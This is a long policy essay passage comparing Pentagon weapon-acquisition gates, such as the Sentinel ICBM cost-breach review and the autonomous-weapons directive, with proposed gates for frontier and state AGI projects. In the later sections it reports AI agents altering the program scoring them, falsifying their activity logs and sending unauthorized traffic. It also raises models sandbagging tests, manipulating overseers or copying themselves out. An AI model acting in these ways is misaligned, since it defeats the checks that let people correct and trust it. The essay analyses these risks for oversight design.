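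Pentagon officials relied on existing nuclear policy to show that Sentinel was essential to national security. A 2022 review had reaffirmed that the United States would keep nuclear weapons on land, at sea and on bombers. General James Slife, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, argued that widely scattered silos are hard for an enemy to target and that their crews can respond quickly, and he pointed to China's growth as a nuclear power. Representative John Garamendi, a leading critic, objected that the 2022 review had not examined whether the country needed as many land-based missiles as it has. But it would be odd to settle nuclear strategy in a cost review, and LaPlante could reasonably take the policy as given.

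Taking it as given largely decided the second certification, that no acceptable alternative would cost less. A team led by the Pentagon's cost assessment office examined four or five options, including keeping Minuteman III in service until 2070, putting missiles on road vehicles, and combining different kinds of ground facilities. LaPlante said that each cost too much, fell short of military requirements, or both. The team also considered basing the Navy's Trident D5 missile on land, but officials rejected this because it would save little and a single fault in the Trident could then disable both the land and sea forces.

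Under the law, only options that meet the military requirement count as alternatives. A government AGI project meant to keep pace with a rival could easily pass the same test, because its leaders could rule out any slower or more limited project as failing the requirement.

Garamendi and Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Air Force to estimate the cost of shorter Minuteman extensions, to 2030, 2040 or 2050. Liang reports that the Pentagon did not consider them. A shorter extension might have given engineers time to finish designing the ground segment before the Pentagon committed to the program again, though it would not have replaced Sentinel permanently.

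For the third certification, the cost assessment director found the new estimate reasonable. Hunter said the estimate had a 50 percent confidence level, meaning the final cost was as likely to be above it as below it.

The fourth certification was that Sentinel mattered more than the programs that would lose money to pay for it, but nobody had chosen those programs. Slife said that none of the extra cost would fall within the next five years or so and that officials would decide on cuts when Sentinel returned for Milestone B. *Sentinel ICBM Survives Pentagon Review as Costs Jump 81%* (Tirpak, 2024) reports that the Air Force would apparently have to find all the money itself. LaPlante therefore ranked Sentinel above unnamed programs, which is much easier than taking funding from a specific bomber or satellite.

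To support the fifth certification, that managers could control costs, the Air Force pointed to a new oversight committee of its most senior leaders and a program executive officer working only on land-based missiles. It was also raising the rank of the general in charge of its nuclear weapons center. LaPlante still ordered the Air Force to ensure the restructured program had suitable management, so the certification was partly a promise about future management. In December 2025 the Pentagon took responsibility for Sentinel away from the Air Force.

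### Work without an approval

Development of the Sentinel missile continued without interruption after the program lost Milestone B, although Breaking Defense's *Sentinel ICBM to clear key milestone this year, go operational ‘early 2030s’* (2026) says that a restructuring normally halts such work. The Air Force did tell Northrop to halt design and construction of the launch facilities, the source of most of the overrun, but that work resumed after about eight months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM to Have First Launch in 2027*.

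The cost-breach law lets work already under contract continue, and the milestone decision authority can permit new contract actions needed for the restructuring. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any such permission for Sentinel, so it is unclear which work relied on one.

Northrop completed qualification tests of the missile's first two rocket stages, and in February 2026 it was due to start building a prototype silo in Utah. On June 24, officials broke ground in western Nebraska on a project to develop ways of laying the new cables, Air Force Materiel Command reported. In September, the Air Force finished stacking an inert missile to prepare for flight tests (Stassis, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*). The following month, it used a different rocket to test Sentinel's reentry vehicle, which carries the warhead back through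 the atmosphere (Satam, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Tests Mk21A Reentry Vehicle for Sentinel ICBM*).

Much of this work was sensible. A prototype silo and a trial of cable-laying methods provide evidence about the ground segment that officials lacked in 2020, and a complete halt would have delayed that evidence. But Defense One's *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won’t arrive until year’s end* (2026) reported that the Air Force had also taken a Minuteman silo out of service and that crews were pouring concrete for new command centers. Such work makes a later refusal more expensive, and it went ahead before officials had settled the program's new cost.

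### Software and the moving first flight

In February 2026, more than five years after Milestone B, GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* found that the Air Force and Northrop had not finalized the software design or the measures for tracking its development, and were replanning the delivery schedule. Program officials worried that Northrop would not finish the software on time. GAO put the first flight in March 2028, about four years later than first planned, and said the Air Force had no plan for managing the risks of switching from Minuteman.

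General Dale White, who now runs the program, said that GAO's report "does not reflect where we are today." The Air Force had just announced a first flight in 2027. In its July assessment, GAO confirmed the new date but reported that the test had changed. The flight planned for March 2028 would have launched from a silo. The first five missiles will now launch from a pad above ground, and the first silo launch has moved to the spring of 2030, about two years later than planned. Engineers will learn about the missile sooner by flying it from a pad, but those flights will not show whether the new silos work.

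The July assessment also found that programmers had written only about 18 percent of the code. The total had barely changed since late 2024 because the team had gone back to work out the software's requirements first. Setting requirements before writing code is the right order, but a program should ideally do much of this work before entering full development. Only four of Sentinel's 15 critical technologies were mature.

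### A new decision official and an old estimate

White took over Sentinel and several other major programs in December 2025, in a new post under the Secretary of Defense. He told Breaking Defense that he held security, technical, budget, acquisition and hiring authority, and that "there is but one person" making decisions. If his authority includes the milestone decision, White will judge whether his own program is ready, although the Pentagon's cost assessment office and the Air Force's cost agency will still review its cost.

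White also moved the target for the new Milestone B from mid-2027 to late 2026 and said that the program had not lowered its standards to meet the earlier date. However, Congress ended the Milestone B certification in December 2024, so Sentinel can regain its approval under an easier rule than the one that applied when it lost that approval.

During the restructuring, the Air Force also changed its plan and decided to build new silos, because digging out and refitting 450 old ones, each different, would be slower and more dangerous. The Army Corps of Engineers will hire telecommunications companies directly to lay cable instead of going through Northrop.

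| | September 2020 | January 2024 | July 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in 2020 dollars | About $78 billion (implied by the 81% increase) | At least 37% more | $140.9 billion | No new official figure |
| First flight | 2023 | Early 2026 | No date announced | 2027, from a pad |
| First operational capability | 2029 | At least 2 years late | Several years late | Early 2030s |

White treats $141 billion as a cap and said in February that he saw no sign of further growth. But the estimate seems to predate the decision to build new silos, and so to be based on a different plan. Defense One blames the 2024 overrun largely on the discovery that the old silos were unusable, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine places the decision to build new ones in the later restructuring. The Air Force says that new silos will cost less than renovating the old ones. This is plausible, since old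 structures can have hidden problems that are expensive to fix, but outsiders cannot check it without a new estimate.

White told senators in April that the cost estimate would be finished in the summer (Salem, 2026, *Sentinel cost estimate to be provided this summer*). Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* later reported that the new figures were not ready. The program will get its new baseline at Milestone B. Wolfe (2026) reported on December 5, 2026, in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*, that Milestone B approval was close. There was no sign that the Pentagon had granted it.

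### Why nobody could credibly threaten to cancel it

The breach process probably improved Sentinel, because it forced officials to publish a more realistic cost estimate, simplify the launch facilities and test construction methods before building hundreds of silos. But it could not make cancellation a credible threat, because LaPlante had no alternative to Sentinel ready and the government had already decided to keep its missile force.

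The Pentagon still had a working older missile, Minuteman, just as the Space Force had an older system to fall back on when it canceled the GPS control system OCX. But LaPlante's review concluded that Minuteman could not acceptably fill the need all the way to 2070. GAO says that Sentinel's delays could still keep some Minuteman missiles in service through 2050, 14 years past the original date, and that the Air Force will have to ration parts for their test flights. The Pentagon may therefore end up extending Minuteman for about as long as Garamendi and Warren had suggested, without having compared that option with Sentinel when it had the chance.

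A backup takes years to prepare, so officials have to start paying for one long before a breach, as Schriever did with the Titan missile in the 1950s. A backup for Sentinel would have been expensive too, and the program's defenders could argue that the money was better spent on Sentinel itself. But without a backup, the official at each later gate will have the same reason to approve. When Breaking Defense asked in February 2026 whether Minuteman needed another life extension program, White said he "wouldn't call it likely."

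## Gates for military and frontier AI, 2012-2026

In milestone and cost-breach reviews, officials mostly judge whether a weapon will work at a tolerable price. Since November 2012 the Pentagon has also had a gate, concerned mainly with safety, for weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own. Of all the Pentagon's rules, this gate most closely resembles the proposed AI scaling gates, but it covers only weapons. AI companies have written gates for their own models, and in June 2026 the government made one company withdraw two models, even though the government's testing framework was officially voluntary.

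### Two reviews for autonomous weapons

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, contains the rules. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that searches a valley for tanks and attacks the ones it finds is autonomous. If it instead sends pictures to a soldier who picks out a tank, it is semi-autonomous, even though software found the tank and will steer the drone into it.

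The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. For a major program, formal development begins at Milestone B, so the directive adds a safety review to an existing gate. The milestone decision is made by one official, often from the service that wants the weapon, while the safety review requires approval from all three officials, none of whom reports to that service.

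| Subject | Before development, the reviewers verify that | Before fielding, they verify that |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, doctrine and training allow it |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safety features are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
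| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have covered realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

At the first review, the officials also check that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area its commanders intend. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request instructions from an operator.

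The duty to verify these points is stronger than the current duty at Milestone B, where the official only has to consider a list of factors. But the standards are loose. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary by weapon and situation. The directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but it gives no figure for those levels.

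Two features would be useful in an AI gate. One is that an approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions or targets change so much that the original approval no longer covers it. The other is that the second review applies however the Pentagon buys the weapon, so even a drone on the middle tier, the fast path that skips the usual milestones, needs approval before troops use it in operations.

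Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, and neither do non-lethal systems, such as some jammers, that act only against equipment. Supervised defenses that shoot down incoming missiles or drones are also exempt when an attack could come too fast for a person to approve each shot. The Department of Defense limited this last exemption in 2012 to defending crewed bases and vehicles, and extended it in 2023 to defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review.

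### No refusal on the public record

There is no public count of the weapons that have gone through the senior review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required it. In February 2023 it was still unclear whether any had gone through it. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed lethal autonomous weapons.

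Breaking Defense gave two possible explanations for the 2019 statement: either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or any that did had received a waiver. The timing of the first review may also have mattered. According to War on the Rocks, that review comes after experimentation and prototyping, so a service could test an autonomous weapon for years without approval.

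Managers may also have kept an operator in charge of choosing targets to avoid the review. If so, the directive would have succeeded if the operator had enough time and information to make a real choice. In any case, no weapon had to pass the review in its first seven years, so that period provides almost no evidence of how strict the reviewers would be.

The reviewers may soon have more work. The Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. The fiscal 2027 budget request for the group was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the military's adoption of drones and robots.

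The Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to begin operating by October 1, 2027, with some of the powers of a military service. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that planners must consult Congress by the end of December about the command's authority to buy equipment. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary," according to the memo. The 2023 directive also applies to combatant commands, so the new command would still need the three officials' approval for an autonomous weapon. But its commander will be appointed to field such weapons quickly and will probably press for fast approvals or waivers.

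### Waivers for urgent need

Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them "in cases of urgent military need." The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver can last. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the general requirement for realistic testing remains. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the waiver a significant loophole that the Pentagon had carried over from the 2012 directive.

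Some power to waive review makes sense. If an enemy were jamming the radio links to American drones, a weapon that could finish its mission without a link might save lives that week, while the reviews might take months. But urgent need is most likely to arise in a war, when troops would use the weapon at once and on a large scale, so the Deputy Secretary would be waiving review when a mistake could do the most harm.

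The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long it should last. The committees do not have to approve the waiver. The previous year's act also requires the Pentagon to report to them annually, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Congress may therefore know how often officials use the gate, although the public does not.

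### Software that picks the targets

The directive excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon. CSIS argues that the directive's focus on drones and munitions is out of date, because the software that directs them increasingly makes the important decisions. Such software can combine feeds from many sensors, assign targets and determine when to strike. One example is the Maven Smart System, used for intelligence and targeting, which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made a formal Pentagon program in March 2026. CSIS would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

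That would close one gap but leave another. Suppose a program ranks 200 possible targets and an officer approves each one after looking at it for five seconds. The system would be semi-autonomous under both the existing definition and CSIS's because the officer still makes the decision, but the officer would have little chance of catching an error. A rule based on who formally decides can fail to cover a system that people have come to depend on almost completely.

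CSIS favors experimenting with autonomy in training and exercises now, arguing that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from using autonomous weapons in Ukraine. This is a fair argument for testing early, but it doesn't settle what standard a weapon should meet before troops rely on it.

The exclusions matter even more for a state AGI project, because a general-purpose model in training is not a weapon. The directive would not apply to it, however capable it became. Officials would have no reason to hold a senior review until someone proposed letting the finished model choose targets.

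### New orders in 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until September 3, to issue it and requires a review every year after that. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the new version. A yearly review could help the rules keep pace with AI, but it also gives officials a regular opportunity to loosen them. The Pentagon can change the directive without a vote in Congress, but it must tell the defense committees within 30 days.

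The memorandum mainly aims to get AI into use faster. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff "without delay." It also requires that the systems they adopt be reliable and controllable, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties and privacy law. The memorandum does require testing and control, but it names no official who must approve a general-purpose AI system before an agency uses it, so an agency could find a serious fault in a test without having to stop deployment.

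The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contract terms or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system on which their missions depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum followed a public dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defense contractors from working with it.

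There is a good case for the new contract terms. Troops should not lose a system in the middle of an operation because an executive changed his mind, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how the military fights. But the terms also remove a possible check from outside the Pentagon. If a supplier discovered after delivery that its model was unsafe, it could warn the government but could not withdraw the model on its own.

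Under the same memorandum, agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. An agency head can make an exception for up to a year if national security requires it, but must report it to two of the President's senior advisers within 30 days. The 2023 directive sets no such time limit on waivers of a weapon's safety review.

Congress may put some of the rules for autonomous weapons into law. On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027 with new provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a framework that stresses human judgment and ultimate human responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Much of the language comes from the *Responsible Artificial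 Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed that would set requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons and AI capabilities.

Moving the review from directive to law could matter more than any change in the wording. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, but it could not repeal a review that Congress required, and could waive one only as far as the law allowed. Congress could still weaken the requirement, as it did when it replaced the Milestone B certification with a duty to consider.

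### Company policies as voluntary gates

The companies that build the most advanced AI have gates of their own, usually called scaling policies or safety frameworks. A company lists capabilities that would be dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. It promises to add safeguards if a model crosses a threshold or, in some cases, to stop developing or releasing the model.

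Hastings-Woodhouse compared several of these policies in September 2025. OpenAI's policy called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. (Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms.) If effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice. More frequent tests make it less likely that a dangerous ability will appear unnoticed between them.

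Many of the thresholds were vague. Anthropic expected to reach the next level of its safety scale within two years but had not specified which capabilities would put a model there. Elon Musk's company xAI had named the tests it would use, but not the scores that would require it to act. When a threshold is undefined, a manager can usually find a reason to say that a model hasn't crossed it.

A company also writes its own policy, judges whether it has complied and can change the terms. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of its policy that compliance might require breakthroughs in showing that a model was safe. The company said this implied a commitment to pause if its models advanced faster than the evidence for their safety. Anthropic also added a clause that let it lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead.

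In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics raised that decision again in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers objected that Anthropic was warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported the dispute in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

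The best argument for dropping the commitments is that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. This could well be true, but every developer can make the same argument, so a promise to pause that depends on what rivals do will rarely bind anyone while the race is close. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a single government project could avoid this problem at home by applying one set of thresholds to all the work. Such a project would still face rivals abroad.

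### Two models withdrawn

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could compel AI companies to act, not just ask them to keep their promises. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used its export powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes one view that the result is a licensing system in practice.

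Directive 3000.09 gives the Pentagon a detailed written gate for autonomous weapons, but no refusal under it is publicly known. The government had no formal gate for commercial AI models, yet it took two of them off the market for 19 days. Both models came back, so by the standard used for weapon programs this was a delay rather than a stop. But officials acted within days, faster than any cost-breach review, and against a company with a great deal to lose.

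This kind of power is attractive in an emergency because officials can act without having foreseen the danger and written a rule for it. It is much less useful as a regular gate, because developers can't prepare evidence for a test that nobody has described, and outsiders can't tell whether officials acted because of safety, security or politics. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

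The June case is also weak evidence about a state AGI project. The Commerce Department was acting against a private company whose delays did the government little harm. In a state project, officials would have to delay a model that their own government had paid for and was waiting to use.

### A board with the power to refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse has worked out in some detail how a state AGI project could give people the power to hold it up. She takes no position on whether the government should run such a project, but in 2024 a congressional commission on China called for one on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Her design would require approval at four kinds of checkpoint in the life of each model:

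1. before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data;
2. after pre-training but before post-training, in which developers refine the model's skills and add safety features;
3. before internal deployment, when the project's own staff would start using the model, for example to speed up AI research;
4. before the project gives the model more access to systems, data or computing power.

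The first checkpoint comes before a model exists, earlier than most company policies would require any public notice. Hastings-Woodhouse starts there because a powerful model could cause harm before its training is complete, such as by copying itself to outside computers or manipulating its overseers. The third checkpoint matters because a model that only the staff can use could still speed up AI research faster than they can follow. The board could approve some internal uses and refuse others.

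At each checkpoint, the technical teams would present a safety case to a board, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve the next step. If the teams could not show that the model was safe enough, the project would not go on. The proposal includes no waiver for urgent need. The board would set the acceptable level of risk in advance, perhaps with a lower limit for an irreversible loss of control than for other dangers. Each safety case would also include a plan for emergencies after the model was in use.

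She does not fix the size of the board or the supermajority. If the board had five members and needed a two-thirds vote, four would have to agree, so any two could block a model. A simple majority would be enough for minor decisions that the project could easily reverse, such as adopting a new test. Restarting training after a pause could also require a supermajority.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian-led board of experts in the risks of AI. Congress would give it legal authority to decide whether the project could train a much larger model or use a finished one for specified research. Her closest precedents are two nuclear safety bodies whose members the President appoints and the Senate confirms. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can inspect weapons plants and require the Department of Energy to respond to its recommendations, but not to accept them. The Nuclear Regulatory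 Commission can make binding rules, and she wants the AI board to have binding power too.

Finding board members would be hard. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She suggests recruiting from independent safety organizations and among people who have tested defense technology. The board would judge only technical safety, and others would decide how the government should use AI or negotiate with rivals. She admits that these questions are hard to separate, because fear of a rival could affect how much risk the members accept.

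Two other groups would check the teams' work. An internal audit team would look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods. Before every checkpoint, a separate team with no responsibility for managing risk would estimate the probability of each kind of disaster. Its job resembles that of the Pentagon's independent cost analysts, but those analysts can use decades of records from past weapons programs. As Hastings-Woodhouse concedes, there is no established way to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe.

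### Who could pull the cord

Checkpoints would not help if a model became dangerous between them, so Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff order an immediate halt to a training run. She compares this to the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop production. The staff member would take the order to a single designated person, who would carry it out. That person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

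A longer pause would need approval from more senior people. Staff might have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams within an hour, and the board and a senior government official would be told of a credible threat within several more hours. The board would make the final decision on whether to resume. The President could also order a halt, for example during a crisis with a country alarmed by the project's progress.

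Giving so many people this power creates a risk of sabotage or needless interruptions. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that staff could instead request a pause, which the audit or risk team would have to consider quickly. But she thinks letting staff pause training immediately is safer if an AI system might improve itself within hours, a possibility she calls speculative. Losing an hour of training to a false alarm would matter little by comparison. Staff being afraid to use the power would be more worrying, so she also recommends whistleblower protections and a way to challenge decisions anonymously.

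### Evidence that may not exist

The safety case is the difficult part of the design. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the usual practice, in which a developer prepares the case before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and the decision-makers then receive it. Nuclear power and other hazardous industries already work this way. The paper concludes that more work is needed before safety cases can substantially inform decisions about advanced AI.

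Nuclear regulators can ask for a reactor design with less than one expected large core meltdown in 10,000 years, because engineers understand how reactors fail. Developers do not understand the inner workings of AI models nearly as well. A faulty missile can pass a poor test by luck, but an AI model may recognize that it is being tested and deliberately perform badly, or hide what it would do once in use.

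Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that full safety cases are not yet possible for models significantly more advanced than those of 2025, but insists that the project should hold to that standard. She concludes that "pauses are likely to be necessary." During a pause, researchers would try to develop the missing evidence, and a separate team would work on ways to verify an international agreement to slow AI development. If they never found that evidence, the project's leaders would have to be willing to give up on building AGI quickly.

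Hastings-Woodhouse takes her precedents mainly from nuclear safety, aviation and manufacturing rather than weapons milestones. The Pentagon's directive borrows more directly from acquisition rules, since it ties its first review to Milestone B, but its reviewers can approve a weapon based on a sound design and a plan for tests. Hastings-Woodhouse would demand evidence of safety at every checkpoint, including the first. Her standard is much better for a technology that could cause irreversible harm, but a president in a race with a rival would be strongly tempted to relax it, perhaps by appointing board members who would accept a weaker case.

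## What the acquisition record implies for an AI scaling gate

Officials have weakened the gates on weapons programs in ways that would also weaken an AI scaling gate. But some of the lessons apply poorly to AI, because a large AI model is very different from a fighter jet or a missile.

Writers looking for precedents for AI governance have often turned to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology. Rules for acquiring weapons have the same weakness as a precedent, because officials can judge a bomber against a stated mission, while one AI model might both write software and plan a battle. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on the safety of critical systems such as aircraft flight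 controls, put "What is the system?" first among their questions for AI developers in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). For a model, the answer changes whenever someone gives it new tools or access.

A few writers on AI have drawn on defense experience. O'Connor, a former Air Force flight test engineer, applies the lessons of flight testing to AI. ARI's *The New Iron Triangle* uses the F-35 to illustrate the old rule that a program cannot have speed, low cost and high capability together. Nobody appears to have compared AI gates with the Pentagon's record of refusing programs.

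### Where the comparison breaks down

Officials have often approved unrealistic cost estimates, even though a cost breach can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Safety evidence leaves far more room for wishful thinking, because AI developers have no agreed unit for measuring danger.

Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, suggested that nuclear power should cause at most about one death a year for every 10,000 people, and that designers should aim for 10,000 times fewer. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), who describe his proposal in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and safety groups are now choosing their own, laxer thresholds and using an arms race with China to justify them.

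Unlike an F-35, an AI model can also interfere with the evidence used to judge it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests altered the program that was scoring them and falsified their own activity logs. Tampering makes an AI gate harder to run, but systems that tamper with their tests are also the ones that most need an outside check.

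Lockheed could repair faulty F-35s, but nobody can recall an AI model after thieves have copied it. This affects how sure an official should be before approving a model. If a wrong approval is as bad as a wrong refusal, it makes sense to approve a model whose chance of failure is below 50 percent. If a wrong approval is 99 times as bad, the chance has to be below 1 percent. Khlaaf and Myers West consider existential risk from AI speculative, but they still want military AI to meet the thresholds that apply to other safety-critical systems. The case for a demanding gate therefore doesn't depend on whether existential risk is speculative.

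Weapon milestones come years apart, but in early 2026 Anthropic introduced two leading models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, within 61 days of each other. A critical-breach review can take about four times that long. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that the second model improved on the first by as much as models had previously improved in about six months. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's models have been improving about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years, as measured by pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text it has not seen). A board that took six months to review each model would often be judging one that the project had already replaced.

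The pace also makes a gate more necessary, because staff may not understand a warning in time. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but did not recognize its wider significance until an audit in July.

The Pentagon has always had rivals in mind, but when a new weapon was late, it could often rely on an older one, such as the Minuteman missile. A country that fell behind in AI might have no such fallback, so its leaders would find it harder to accept a refusal to approve further scaling, whether or not the model was safe.

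AI gates should be easier to enforce than weapons gates in one respect, because an AI project can use the same chips for something else, while a canceled fighter leaves an idle factory. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company slows down by cutting the share of its computing power that goes to improving capabilities from 66 percent to 20 percent. About half then goes to serving customers. A state AGI project might have few customers, but it would have plenty of safety research to use the chips for.

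### How a project could get past the gate

Using an unapproved model inside the project is the closest counterpart to building F-35s before testing them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models already produce most of the code at major AI companies. A model can therefore help build its successor before anyone proposes to release the model itself. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), charts that Anthropic published in December show three models from August, September and November that it had not released. The company may have tested them carefully, but a gate that covered only release would not have required it to. An AI project could call heavy internal use a pilot, much as the Pentagon bought F-35s for years under the label of low-rate production.

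Raising a danger threshold works like rebaselining. Suppose a project must stop if a model raises amateurs' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task by more than a quarter over the previous model's rate. The rate starts at 10 percent, and four successive models each raise it by a fifth. None crosses the threshold, yet the rate more than doubles, to almost 21 percent. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a leading AI company to modify its threshold, or find another way to ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

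A developer can also keep the threshold but attach mild consequences to it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met one of its own thresholds, for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The company measures that pace against what it would expect without much help from AI, which is a sensible guard against rebaselining. But it plans to respond with closer monitoring, security research and reports, and Zinner describes no halt. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Its threshold therefore resembles a significant cost breach, which requires only a report.

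A secret AI project could avoid the gate entirely, as a highly sensitive classified program can. Secrecy can also weaken a review that does take place. When the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence on the pace of its research, redactions kept METR from sharing the company's forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, and a government would have stronger reasons to keep such forecasts secret. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a government classify the content of a decision record but never its existence, so Congress would at least know that somebody had approved a model.

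The argument that the country is in an AI race could serve the same purpose as certifying that a weapon is "essential to the national security." Anthropic's *2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and that Chinese laboratories are not far behind. Even if this is right, it applies equally to a carefully tested model and one developed recklessly, so an official cannot use it to tell them apart.

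### Five rules and the objections to them

The Pentagon could order F-35s each year without waiting for the full-rate production decision. An AI gate should therefore control money and computing power directly, much as McNamara's comptroller withheld funds for unapproved phases. An agency outside the project could release enough of both for one stage at a time.

The best objection to locking computing power is that safety researchers need it too, so a lock could prevent the experiments that would justify approval. The agency could set some aside for them, but someone would then have to decide which experiments count as safety work. Dean and Larsen concede that basic company logs would be unreliable if a developer had strong reasons to cheat, though they think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

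The project should also record its danger thresholds before it trains its first model, and measure every later model against them. The Pentagon could hide cost growth by replacing its baselines until Congress also required comparison with the original ones. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends setting a lower threshold for reporting a dangerous capability than for pausing, to give the board an early warning.

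The first thresholds will partly be guesses. A test may turn out to measure something harmless, and people will soon lose patience with a gate that keeps stopping work because of it. The board should be able to correct a threshold, as long as the project cannot do so itself and the original figure stays on the record.

Waivers also need limits, like those Congress removed from the Milestone B law in December 2024. A waiver from an AI gate should require the signature of one senior official outside the project, who could not delegate the decision. The waiver should expire after perhaps 30 days, and Congress should be told of it immediately.

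If an emergency outlasts a waiver, the official could renew it by signing again and giving new reasons. A harder problem is that when waivers are burdensome, officials are tempted to avoid them by calling a weak safety case strong, so someone else has to judge the evidence.

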